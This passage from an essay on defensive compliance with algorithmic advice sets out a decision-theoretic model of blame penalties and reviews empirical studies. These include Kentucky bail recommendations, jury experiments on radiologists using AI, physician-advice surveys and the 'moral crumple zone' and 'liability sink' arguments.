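McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a mathematical model of how these two things combine. An operator chooses between a cautious action, such as treating, and a risky one, such as waiting. Caution is a mistake if there was no danger, and it then costs $c_I$. Taking the risk is a mistake if there was danger, and it then costs $c_{II}$. Suppose a missed case of sepsis is nine times as bad as a needless treatment, so $c_I = 1$ and $c_{II} = 9$. If the chance of danger is $p$, caution costs $(1-p)\,c_I$ on average and taking the risk costs $p\,c_{II}$. The two are equal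 at

$$p^* = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II}} = \frac{1}{10}$$

so the operator should take the risk whenever the chance of danger is 10 percent or less. At 8 percent, the nurse should wait. Treating 100 such patients would mean 92 needless treatments, at a cost of 92, while treating none of them would miss 8 cases, at a cost of 72.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that a missed case is 9 times as bad as a needless treatment. Someone who thinks it is 20 times as bad should treat at a probability of 8 percent, with or without an alert.

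### A penalty for overriding an alarm

Now suppose the machine recommends treatment, and the nurse expects a blame penalty, $D_{II}$, if she declines and the patient does have sepsis. The patient is no worse off for it, but the nurse's threshold falls. With $D_{II} = 10$,

$$\frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + D_{II}} = \frac{1}{20}$$

She now waits only if the chance of sepsis is 5 percent or less, so she treats at 8 percent. Both she and the hospital should consider the treatment unnecessary if they look only at the patient's interests.

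The surer the nurse is that the patient does not have sepsis, the larger the penalty needed to make her treat. If she puts the chance of sepsis at 8 percent, any penalty above 2.5 is enough. At 2 percent it would have to be more than 40, and at 1 percent more than 90, or ten times the harm of the missed case. A nurse who was certain that the patient did not have sepsis would override however large the penalty was, because she would see no risk of incurring it.

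That doesn't fit Beebe's case well, because she said she was sure. Either she had some doubt, or she expected trouble for departing from the protocol even if she was right. McLaughlin and Spiess model the second possibility as a fixed cost $d$ for any override, right or wrong. The threshold is then $(c_I - d)/(c_I + c_{II})$. Setting $d$ to 0.5 lowers it to 5 percent, the same as a penalty of 10 that applies only to errors. If $d$ is more than 1, the nurse will treat a patient she knows is healthy. An awkward conversation after every override could therefore change more decisions than a severe punishment after a rare disaster.

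### A penalty for overriding an all-clear

The penalty can also work in the other direction. Imagine a plant operator who sees signs of a leak while the monitoring system recommends carrying on. A needless shutdown costs 1 and a missed leak costs 9. If the operator expects an extra penalty, $D_I = 2$, for shutting down needlessly against the system's advice, the threshold rises:

$$\frac{c_I + D_I}{c_I + c_{II} + D_I} = \frac{3}{12}$$

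The operator now overrides the all-clear only if they think the chance of a leak is above 25 percent, up from 10 percent. An operator who estimates the chance at 20 percent would have overridden the all-clear before, but now follows it.

| | Alarm, with sepsis at 8% | All-clear, with a leak at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from the cautious action | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Expected loss from the risky action | 0.72 | 1.80 |
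| Expected cost of overriding, penalty included | 1.52 | 2.40 |
| What the operator does | Treats | Carries on |
| Avoidable loss | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The smaller penalty causes five times as much damage here. Fear of dismissing an alarm can lead to a loss of at most 1, when the nurse treats someone who doesn't need it. Fear of doubting an all-clear can lead to a loss of nearly 9, if the operator ignores an almost certain leak.

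McLaughlin and Spiess expect people to be penalized less for needless caution than for too little caution. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test is unlikely to be sued, and nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released. This expectation is reasonable for doctors and judges, but less convincing for pilots or plant operators, whose caution stops work and costs money that day.

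### Where the penalty comes from

A penalty can come from audits, lawsuits or public criticism. Grayson Baird, who studies radiology and law at Brown University, says in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Baird adds that patients and everyone else who pays for health care bear the cost of the resulting extra tests.

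The operator's choice depends on the blame they expect, even if observers would not assign it. The evidence conflicts on whether observers really do assign more blame. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy found no such effect for judges, while Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, cite American experiments in which lay jurors were harder on physicians who rejected AI advice.

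The penalty could also be purely psychological. People tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. McLaughlin and Spiess show that people who compare their results with what the recommended action would have produced, and weigh losses $\lambda$ times as heavily as gains, act as if they faced penalties of $(\lambda - 1)$ times the loss each mistake causes. With $\lambda = 2$, the nurse's threshold would be about 5 percent after an alarm and 18 percent after an all-clear. These thresholds don't depend on anyone threatening her, so a promise not to punish wrong overrides would not change them.

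Extra liability for disagreeing with a recommendation distorts an operator's decision, but liability for harm does not in itself. In the model in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025), it is best for the user of an algorithm to bear full liability, as long as the user judges the algorithm's accuracy correctly. If users overrate it, sharing liability with the manufacturer can work better. A nurse who had to answer for a missed case in the same way whatever the machine recommended would have good reason to weigh the patient's loss as her own.

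The decision also depends on whether people are blamed for following bad advice. Sánchez points out that a clinician may be liable for following an incorrect recommendation as well as for rejecting a correct one. The threshold depends on how bad each mistake is relative to the other, so in the sepsis example an extra penalty of about 1.1 for needless treatment on the machine's advice would offset the penalty of 10 and bring the threshold back to 10 percent. The nurse would then make the right choice, although she would be more worried.

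When using the machine is optional, an operator can avoid the penalty by not using it. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University modelled physicians who choose when to use AI. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) reports that physicians in the model use AI too much when they expect it to agree with them. Because they might have to depart from its advice, they avoid it when they are unsure, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

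### When a recommendation does more harm than good

The penalty also discourages operators from acting on what they know. Of 2,000 patients at the hypothetical hospital, 100 have sepsis. The alert goes off for 80 of them and for 190 patients without sepsis. The nurses can also see the sign that is five times as common in patients without sepsis as in those with it.

| | Missed cases | Needless treatments | Total cost |
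|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Alert, no blame penalty | 28 | 95 | 347 |
| Alert, penalty of 10 | 20 | 190 | 370 |

Without an alert, no patient's chance of sepsis reaches 10 percent, so the nurses treat nobody. With an alert and no penalty, they treat only the flagged patients who lack the sign. The penalty makes them treat every flagged patient, so checking for the sign no longer affects whom they treat. The penalty cancels only 23 of the 553 points the alert saves, so the alert is still well worth having.

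A poor enough alert can make the nurse's decisions worse. If an alert goes off at random, it gives her no information, so a patient at 8 percent stays at 8 percent, but she now treats a patient she would have left alone. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if the penalty is large and the machine has much less information than the operator, any recommendation can be worse than none. This could not happen without a penalty, because an operator who understood the recommendation could ignore it.

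### Changing what the machine recommends

If an employer cannot remove the penalty, the system's designer can work around it. The simplest way is to reduce how often the system makes the recommendation that workers are afraid to override. If nurses are afraid to override "treat", the system should recommend treatment only at a higher level of risk, leaving more patients to the nurses' judgement. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, under some technical assumptions, raising the threshold is the right direction when the penalty is small. The drawback is that some patients whose risk was worth mentioning no longer set off an alert.

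The system can also be allowed to answer "don't know", which gives the operator a third possible message. Under the model's assumptions, nobody can blame an operator for an error made without a recommendation to follow. McLaughlin and Spiess show that, with this option, a well-designed system and its operator can always do at least as well together as the better of the two would alone.

A toy case illustrates both ideas. The machine and the operator each see one of two random numbers between 0 and 1, and there is danger if the numbers add up to 1 or more. With the sepsis costs, the formulas give an expected loss of 450 per 1,000 cases for the operator alone and 225 with a two-way recommendation. A penalty of 10 raises the latter to 228, and recommending caution less often removes almost none of that increase. Adding "don't know" as a third recommendation lowers the loss to 151. With no penalty,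 the loss would have been 150, so nearly all of the gain comes from the extra information in a third answer, and very little from relieving blame.

The penalty does little harm in that case because the two numbers together determine the outcome, and the operator is often close to certain. McLaughlin and Spiess expect it to matter more where the outcome stays uncertain, as in their other toy case. There, the chance of danger is the average of the two numbers, each mistake counts as a loss of 1, and the operator sees the machine's risk score instead of a recommendation. A high score still works as a recommendation to be careful. The designer can't make high scores less frequent without misreporting the risk, but can withhold mid-range scores, which are the least useful for deciding what to do. The table gives the losses for a penalty of 2.

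| | Expected loss per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Operator alone | 375 |
| Score shown, no penalty | 333 |
| Score shown, penalty of 2 | 354 |
| Middle 41 percent of scores withheld, penalty of 2 | 340 |

In this example, the penalty removes half the machine's benefit, and withholding scores recovers two-thirds of the lost benefit. If the designer is mistaken and there is no penalty, withholding the same scores raises the loss from 333 to 336. This increase is small, but it would be larger if operators had little information of their own.

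Developers have begun to build such systems. McLaughlin and Spiess mention a sepsis algorithm from 2021 that can return "I don't know". *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* examined a second model that hides unreliable predictions in emergency triage, but it simulated the clinicians' decisions, so its results don't show how real clinicians would respond to a missing prediction. A nurse might take a blank screen for an all-clear. A hospital that stored the hidden scores could also bring the blame back if a reviewer later found that the system had scored the patient at 45 percent.

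McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that if operators can already see the full risk score, adding an explicit recommendation only distorts their decisions. This assumes the operator and the designer agree on how bad each mistake is. If they disagree, pressure to follow the recommendation can improve decisions from the designer's point of view.

### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Kentucky's legislature disagreed with its judges in this way. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 of these decisions, made between March 2011 and June 2013. Throughout that period, court officers scored defendants with the same 12-question checklist, which covered past convictions, missed court dates and similar matters. They told the judge by phone whether the risk of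 rearrest or failure to appear was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24).

On June 8, 2011, a new law added a recommendation that judges not require money from defendants with low or moderate risk. There was no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring didn't change. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

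This separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction, although employers usually introduce the two together. Judges could already learn the risk level before the law, so if they cared only about that information, the law should not have changed their decisions. But about 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, and before the law judges had required no money in only about a third of cases.

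The first of Albright's two comparisons used high-risk cases, which got no recommendation, as a control group for low- and moderate-risk cases. Lenient decisions in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by 15 percentage points relative to the control group, an increase of about half from a base of 31 percent.

The second included only defendants near the cut-off between 13 and 14 points, who are nearly identical in risk. Before the law, those just below the cut-off were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get a lenient decision than those just above it, partly because the judge heard "moderate" rather than "high". After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. This increase of 6.2 percentage points is about 40 percent of the rate of lenient decisions for defendants just above the cut-off, which was 16 percent.

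However, the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored until then. To estimate how often this happened, Albright used the border between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in lenient decisions there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80 percent of cases. Correcting for the rest leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 percent for marginal cases. The correction is rough because the data include less than three months from before the law.

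A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Some defendants faced only misdemeanour charges and had no points on the checklist, so any judge could see without it that they were low risk. The share of lenient decisions for these defendants also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

### Why reduced liability fits, and what else might

A judge's mistake is visible when a released person commits a crime, but not when a harmless person stays in jail. Albright told the Minneapolis Fed's magazine (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*) that after the law, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". For example, if the legislature took a third of the blame for a release that went wrong, the judge's personal cost would fall from 9 to 6, and the risk threshold for release would rise from 10 to 14 percent.

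The Kentucky judge gets some protection for following the recommendation, which is slightly different from the blame penalty the nurse faces for overriding one. Judges might also have feared criticism for being harsher than the law advised, but that is less likely when harsh mistakes stay hidden.

Albright cites other evidence that judges respond to blame. In one study, judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. In another, release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency's algorithm stopped recommending release, though the algorithm's predictions changed at the same time.

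The Kentucky result has other possible explanations. Judges may have followed the law out of respect for the legislature, or because giving a reason for an override took slightly more effort than agreeing. They may also have inferred from the recommendation to release moderate-risk defendants that the danger was acceptable, since the label "moderate" only shows how a defendant compares with others, not how dangerous the defendant is. This last explanation doesn't work well for defendants with no points, but the others do. Albright didn't measure what judges feared and says only that the results are consistent with reduced liability.

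The study also doesn't show that the decisions got better, because it measured whether judges required money. Even after the law, judges overrode the recommendation in about half of the cases in which it was not to require money.

Laboratory effects tend to be smaller. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, describes an experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. We would expect this if blame matters, because the participants could not lose an election over a mistake. But the effect may also have been small because they were making predictions rather than decisions about real people.

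Tennis provides a cleaner test of whether the prospect of embarrassment changes expert decisions. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) compared umpires' calls before and after tournaments introduced Hawk-Eye, a camera system that can overrule them. Hawk-Eye rules after the umpire's call, so it can't have informed that call. After its introduction, umpires called 49.0 percent of close balls in, up from 42.8 percent. They made fewer mistakes on balls that landed in and more on balls that landed out. Wrongly calling a ball out stops a rally that should have continued, which is probably the more embarrassing error. The umpires seem to have raised their threshold for calling a ball out, as the model predicts, although they had received no machine recommendation.

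### Do people use algorithms to avoid blame?

In the most direct experiment, reported in *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch asked 143 managers from German-speaking countries to set production for a maker of walking aids. An adviser, either a human marketing expert or an AI, gave them a deliberately bad forecast, which they could adjust. If the final forecast was off by more than 10 percent, the managers would have to write a justification to a board that doubted their competence. In half the conditions, managers who left the forecast unchanged were exempt from this requirement. In the model's terms, the exemption makes the justification a small penalty for a wrong override.

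| Average adjustment to the bad forecast | No escape | Escape for leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5.05% | 2.76% |
| AI | 5.18% | 5.99% |

Managers accepted a worse forecast to avoid blame when the adviser was human, but not when it was an AI, although the rule protected them from blame equally in both cases. Aschauer and colleagues think managers doubt that their superiors would accept a machine as the one to blame. Managers who felt comfortable interacting with the AI adjusted its forecast less, which fits that explanation.

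But the evidence is weak. The groups had between 23 and 44 people, and the difference between human and AI fell just short of statistical significance. The stakes were also low, since the penalty was only having to write a paragraph of at least 200 characters and total pay was less than two euros. A nurse who could lose their licence has much more reason to choose an option that avoids blame.

Other experiments also suggest that blame is harder to shift to a machine than to a person. *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (2023) found that people prefer human advisers partly because they see them as more responsible. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), slightly more responsibility shifted to a human adviser than to an AI when people followed the advice.

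*Blame the machine?* tested whether people use algorithms to escape unpleasant responsibility. Its 288 participants, mostly young professionals and graduate students in Germany, imagined choosing employees to promote or dismiss, and could delegate the task to an algorithm. If people use algorithms to escape responsibility, they should delegate dismissals more often than promotions, but the difference of 4.4 percentage points was not statistically significant. Seeing the algorithm make errors beforehand lowered delegation by 15 points. The scenario included no boss who could punish a bad choice, so the experiment tested discomfort more than fear of blame.

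These results count against the idea that people follow machines hoping to shift blame onto them. They count less against defensive compliance, which can occur even if nobody blames the machine. A nurse who expects to be disciplined for ignoring an alert has reason to follow it, even if she would still be held responsible for the outcome, as long as ignoring it would be worse for her.

Changing the formal division of responsibility has had mixed effects. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu gave 96 licensed physicians ten written cases each. They made a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their own. Those told they bore full responsibility were right 59.6 percent of the time, against 59.2 percent for a control group given no such statement, perhaps because doctors assume full responsibility anyway.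 Those told they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers were right 49.6 percent of the time, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and their confidence matched their accuracy much less well.

A "dynamic" arrangement, with reminders of responsibility when doctor and AI disagreed, raised accuracy to 71.7 percent. The reminders may have worked by making doctors stop and think rather than by changing whom they expected to be blamed. Each group had only 24 physicians, and they faced no risk of a lawsuit because the patients were imaginary.

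*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that incentives can both cause and reduce over-reliance. Rewards that adapted to the situation made people rely less on bad AI advice and improved results, while fixed rewards led people to game the scheme. An employer who paid nurses for each override would presumably get more overrides, including overrides of correct alerts.

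## Whom jurors, experts and the public blame after a wrong decision

An operator who complies defensively expects other people to blame them more for a mistake if they overrode the machine. Researchers have tested this expectation by describing a mistake to members of the public, or to doctors, and varying what the machine had recommended.

### A missed brain bleed

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published one such test in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked 1,334 adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. For 652 of them it was bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. For the other 682 it was a cancer, and the delay in treatment led to the patient's death. Each participant read one of five versions of the case and then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient,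 as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no AI in the case) | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
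| It found it, and 50% of the scans it flags are normal | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. A correct warning from the AI raised the share of verdicts against the radiologist, compared with no AI. This blame penalty was 16.6 percentage points for the brain bleed and 13.5 points for the cancer. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong gave no clear protection. The share fell from 56.3 to 50.0 percent for the brain bleed, which could be chance, and barely changed for the cancer.

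Jurors may have been inferring carelessness from the AI's result rather than punishing the radiologist for disobeying the software. They had to decide whether a careful radiologist would have seen the bleed, and if the AI found it, it was probably visible. A radiologist who has just been warned also has more reason to look closely. The verdict is equally bad for the radiologist whatever the jurors' reasoning, but if they are drawing an inference from the AI's result, information about how reliable that result is should change their minds.

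### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

In the brain bleed case, the share of participants who sided against the radiologist fell from 72.9 to 48.8 percent when they learned that half of the scans the AI flags are normal. That was not significantly different from the result with no AI. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and are more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they know that it makes mistakes.

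That explanation fits the other error rate less well. An AI that misses an abnormality in only 1 percent of the scans it clears sounds very reliable, yet disclosing this figure also lowered the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist, from 50 to 34 percent. Jurors may have reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see if such a good tool also missed it.

The cancer figures also fell, but by much less, from 78.7 to 73.1 percent and from 63.5 to 56.4 percent. With about 136 people reading each version, chance could easily produce differences of that size. The researchers thought participants might have reacted to how severe the two illnesses and outcomes seemed. A radiologist's lawyer would still want the jury to hear the error rate, but it might not help the defense.

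Sepsis alerts are false even more often than this AI's flags. A nurse who dismissed one could therefore cite the alerts' error rate in her defence, if her hospital had measured it and the court let the jury hear it.

### One reading or two

In a follow-up published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the same group tested whether a radiologist could reduce the penalty by working differently. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a blood thinner that made the bleeding worse and caused irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI, then again with the AI's result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

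According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of the study, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 percent) sided with the patient when the radiologist did a single reading, and 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) did when the radiologist did two. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the second figure is close to the earlier result for a radiologist who had no AI. Two readings therefore seem to remove the penalty, although this compares two separate groups of participants.

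It isn't clear which part of the procedure impressed them. The radiologist in the second version looked at the scan twice and also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, and the preprint acknowledges that either could explain the result. This matters in practice because second looks could be limited to scans where the radiologist disagrees with the AI, whereas forming an independent opinion requires reading every scan before seeing the AI's result, which takes far more time. A third version, in which both readings came after the AI's flag, would separate the two explanations.

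In Xu and colleagues' skin experiment, forming an opinion first also partly protected people from wrong advice, so the practice would be worthwhile even if jurors ignored it.

### When the AI recommends an unusual treatment

Whether a scan shows a bleed is a matter of fact, but a doctor's choice of treatment can depart from the AI's advice, standard medical practice, or both. Legal scholars had warned that doctors who followed nonstandard AI advice would be easier to sue, because negligence law favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this warning on a representative sample of 2,000 American adults.

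Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 milligrams every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 milligrams. Her doctor either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose. The treatment harmed her in every version of the story. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

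Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion often decides a malpractice case, whereas American juries choose between experts hired by each side.

| Average rating | Standard advice accepted | Standard advice rejected | Nonstandard advice accepted | Nonstandard advice rejected |
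|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The 2026 paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. The differences in its own table imply a figure of about 6.07.)

Every group thought rejecting standard advice was less reasonable than accepting it. They rated accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as equivalent, with any difference smaller than half a standard deviation. The scholars' warning therefore looks wrong, or at least one-sided, because turning down unusual advice and giving the ordinary dose did not better protect a doctor from blame.

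A doctor who rejects an AI's advice to give standard care also gives a nonstandard treatment, so part of the low rating may be for the treatment. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose avoids this problem. In 2020, Americans rated a doctor who gave the standard dose 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had recommended the nonstandard dose, a penalty of 1.22 points for disagreeing. The penalty was the same for doctors who gave the nonstandard dose. Disagreeing with the AI therefore lowered the rating almost twice as much as departing from standard care, which lowered it by 0.68 points.

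By 2023 the American penalty for disagreeing had fallen to 0.42 points, and the penalty for nonstandard care to 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues rightly say that the pattern held up, but the effect was only about a third of its former size. Perhaps people had become less impressed by AI.

The German physicians hardly penalised a colleague who overrode the AI to give the standard dose, and the 0.24-point penalty could be chance. The penalty for overriding it to give a nonstandard dose was 0.76 points. German adults showed the opposite pattern, with a penalty of 0.30 points for the standard dose and 0.07 for the nonstandard one, so an expert and the public could judge the same doctor differently.

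If a hospital protocol tells nurses to act on a sepsis alert, following the alert becomes standard care. A nurse who declines is then in the position of the doctor who rejected standard advice, the case every group rated lowest. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that physicians have a strong incentive to follow such advice, but "strong" may overstate differences of half to three-quarters of a point. Even the lowest averages in the newer samples were above 4, the middle of the scale, although the patient had been harmed and the doctor had rejected advice that was both standard and correct.

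### A judge who disagreed with an algorithm

The law professor Harry Surden argued that judges have the same incentive as Beebe. If a judge releases a defendant despite a high risk score and the defendant commits a crime, critics can point to the score. A judge who follows the recommendation can use the score to defend the decision.

In 2024, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy presented almost exactly this situation to members of the American public in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. A judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In some versions, the judge decided alone. In others, the judge had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, recommending either probation or prison. The first study pooled two samples totalling 2,765 people.

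Respondents blamed a judge who had received the algorithm's advice slightly more than one who had decided alone, by 6 percent of the scale if the judge had overridden the advice and 9 percent if the judge had followed it. These increases did not differ significantly from each other or from those for a human adviser. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but this did not reduce how much they blamed the judge. No version changed how likely they were to vote for the judge. In a second study with 1,423 people, the increases in blame were smaller and no longer statistically significant.

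The average combines different responses from people who trust experts and people who don't. The most trusting respondents assigned about 33 percent more blame than the least trusting when the judge overrode the algorithm, and about 17 percent less when the judge followed it. Surden's prediction thus fits people who trust experts highly, but most of the sample trusted them less than that.

The second study also suggests why following the algorithm didn't help. Respondents who read that the judge had followed it were more likely to think the judge should have relied more on their own judgement, and those who thought so assigned more blame. One respondent wrote of judges that "they hold the office." Ozer and colleagues warn that this part of the analysis is fragile.

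### What could reconcile the studies

Part of the contrast between the radiologist and judge results comes from how researchers measured blame. A rise from 56 to 73 percent in verdicts against the radiologist is easier to notice than a rise in the judge's blame equal to 6 percent of the scale. In standard deviations, the radiologist's penalty compared with having no AI is about 0.35 for the brain bleed and 0.30 for the cancer, while the increases in the judge's first study ran from 0.16 to 0.28. The effect on the judge is smaller and, given the second study, may be zero, but the gap is not enormous.

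The results differ more for following bad advice. A radiologist who agreed with a mistaken AI was blamed no more than one without AI, but a judge who agreed with a mistaken algorithm was blamed more than one without an algorithm, at least in the first study. Operators compare the blame they risk by following with the blame they risk by overriding. This gives the radiologist a reason to follow, but not the judge, who risks blame either way.

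A difference between the tasks may explain this. The bleed was already on the scan when the radiologist looked, so the AI's success shows that someone could have found it. The crash had not yet happened when the judge decided, so an algorithm that recommended prison might have been right only by chance.

Participants in the radiology studies also had a standard to apply. In the 2026 follow-up, they learned that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use, and a competent AI's finding on the same scan seems relevant to that standard. Participants who evaluated the judge only reported how much blame they felt, and many apparently believed the judge should not hand over sentencing. Researchers would have to ask the same question about both professions in one experiment to find out how much each of these differences matters.

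In Albright's bail study, Kentucky judges became more lenient once a recommendation supported leniency. One possible explanation is that they expected the public to forgive a mistake made on an algorithm's advice. The survey suggests that this expectation was probably wrong. But Kentucky's recommendation came from the legislature, which may protect judges from blame better than software does, and judges may worry more about newspapers or political opponents than about the average citizen.

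### Blame for an override that nobody could use

Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people hold someone more responsible for a machine's error if that person could in theory have taken control, even if there was no time to do it. Workplaces often answer concerns about automation by pointing out that a person can always step in, but that option also exposes the person to more blame.

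In a survey reported in *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024), 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car in 2035 that swerves into traffic and badly injures two drivers. Half read that the car could only drive itself, and half that it had a manual mode the owner had not chosen. Those who read about the manual mode condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable. Further surveys gave similar results for a surgical robot that cut into a healthy artery, an AI that missed a tumour on an X-ray and a program that lost a widow's fortune.

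An experiment with 454 Americans examined why people blame the human more for an accident when an AI-driven vehicle has a manual mode. The manual mode made participants more inclined to see the human as a cause of the accident and to imagine that the human could have prevented it. Both beliefs were associated with more blame. Telling participants that the AI was safer than a human driver didn't remove the effect.

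A hospital that gives nurses formal authority to override an alert, but not the time or information to do it well in practice, may therefore have increased the blame they will receive and reduced its own. Observers might be more forgiving towards a nurse than towards the car owner, however, because the owner had bought the car and chosen the automatic mode, while a nurse rarely chooses the software.

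The manual mode shifted only some of the blame, and participants still held the manufacturer, or in some scenarios the hospital, more liable than the human. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked about pedestrians killed by cars under shared control. When only one of the two drivers had erred, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine, but they blamed the human more when both had erred. People can easily see an operator who follows a wrong recommendation as part of a similar double mistake, since the machine gave bad advice and the operator failed to catch it.

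### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people who work with automation can take the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish's examples are real accidents, one of which involved an override.

On March 28, 1979, a blocked pipe shut down a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, so cooling water drained away. Backup pumps started automatically, but the operators turned them off because they believed there was too much water in the system. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

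The operators had stopped an automatic action rather than rejected a recommendation, but they were in much the same position as a nurse with an unexplained alert. The automated system received data on the cooling water, but the control room had no direct gauge for it, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also kept the plant running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe, and workers testing valves had followed a procedure that cut corners to save money.

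Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Twenty years later, a journalist said in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

The operators did make the accident worse, so the journalist may well have been right, and calling them scapegoats could excuse a real mistake. Elish accepts that their actions contributed, but objects that they received much more attention than the people who left the gauge out of the control room, who had more influence over what the operators could know.

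Blame does not always fall on the operator, though. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands quickly, and both the press and patients who sued blamed the machine or its maker. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame because the public learned of the overdoses only after months of investigation, and because the technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong. This implies that operators are most likely to be blamed when the accident makes news at once and there was some visible sign of trouble, such as a logged alert.

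### Clinicians as liability sinks

In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024), Lawton, Morgan and colleagues apply Elish's idea to medicine and the law of England and Wales. They fear that clinicians will absorb liability the way a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat from a machine. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, listed being "a potential liability sink" among his conflicts of interest. Under National Health Service guidance, a professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it.

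The argument is that clinicians are easier to sue than software companies. A patient who sues the software company under product liability law has to identify and prove a defect in an opaque system, which requires expensive experts. Software supplied without hardware also does not appear to count as a product under the 1987 statute. Suing the clinician for negligence requires less evidence. If a court finds the clinician negligent, the clinician's employer is liable too, so the patient has a defendant who can pay. The clinician can then try to recover some of the money from the software company, unless the company's contract rules that out.

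*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that the arrangement does harm even if the hospital pays, because a lawsuit still damages the clinician professionally and personally. It adds that companies that never pay for errors have little reason to make their systems better than they need to be to sell. The first point matters most for defensive compliance, since her employer's insurance will not do much to reassure a nurse who fears for her licence.

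Another objection is that clinicians should bear responsibility for the final decision because they make it. This is persuasive when they had the means to judge. Hart, for example, could see the dialysis catheter and knew what fluids would do to failing kidneys. It is much less so when the clinician could not have known about a problem, such as a model being less accurate for some ethnic groups. Lawton and colleagues don't really disagree, since they expect clinicians to accept liability more readily for decisions they understand and control.

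Their argument is a plausible prediction of how patients' lawyers will behave, rather than a count of cases. The radiology experiments can't confirm it because participants could find only for or against the radiologist. In the manual-mode surveys, people could hold a company liable, and they readily did.

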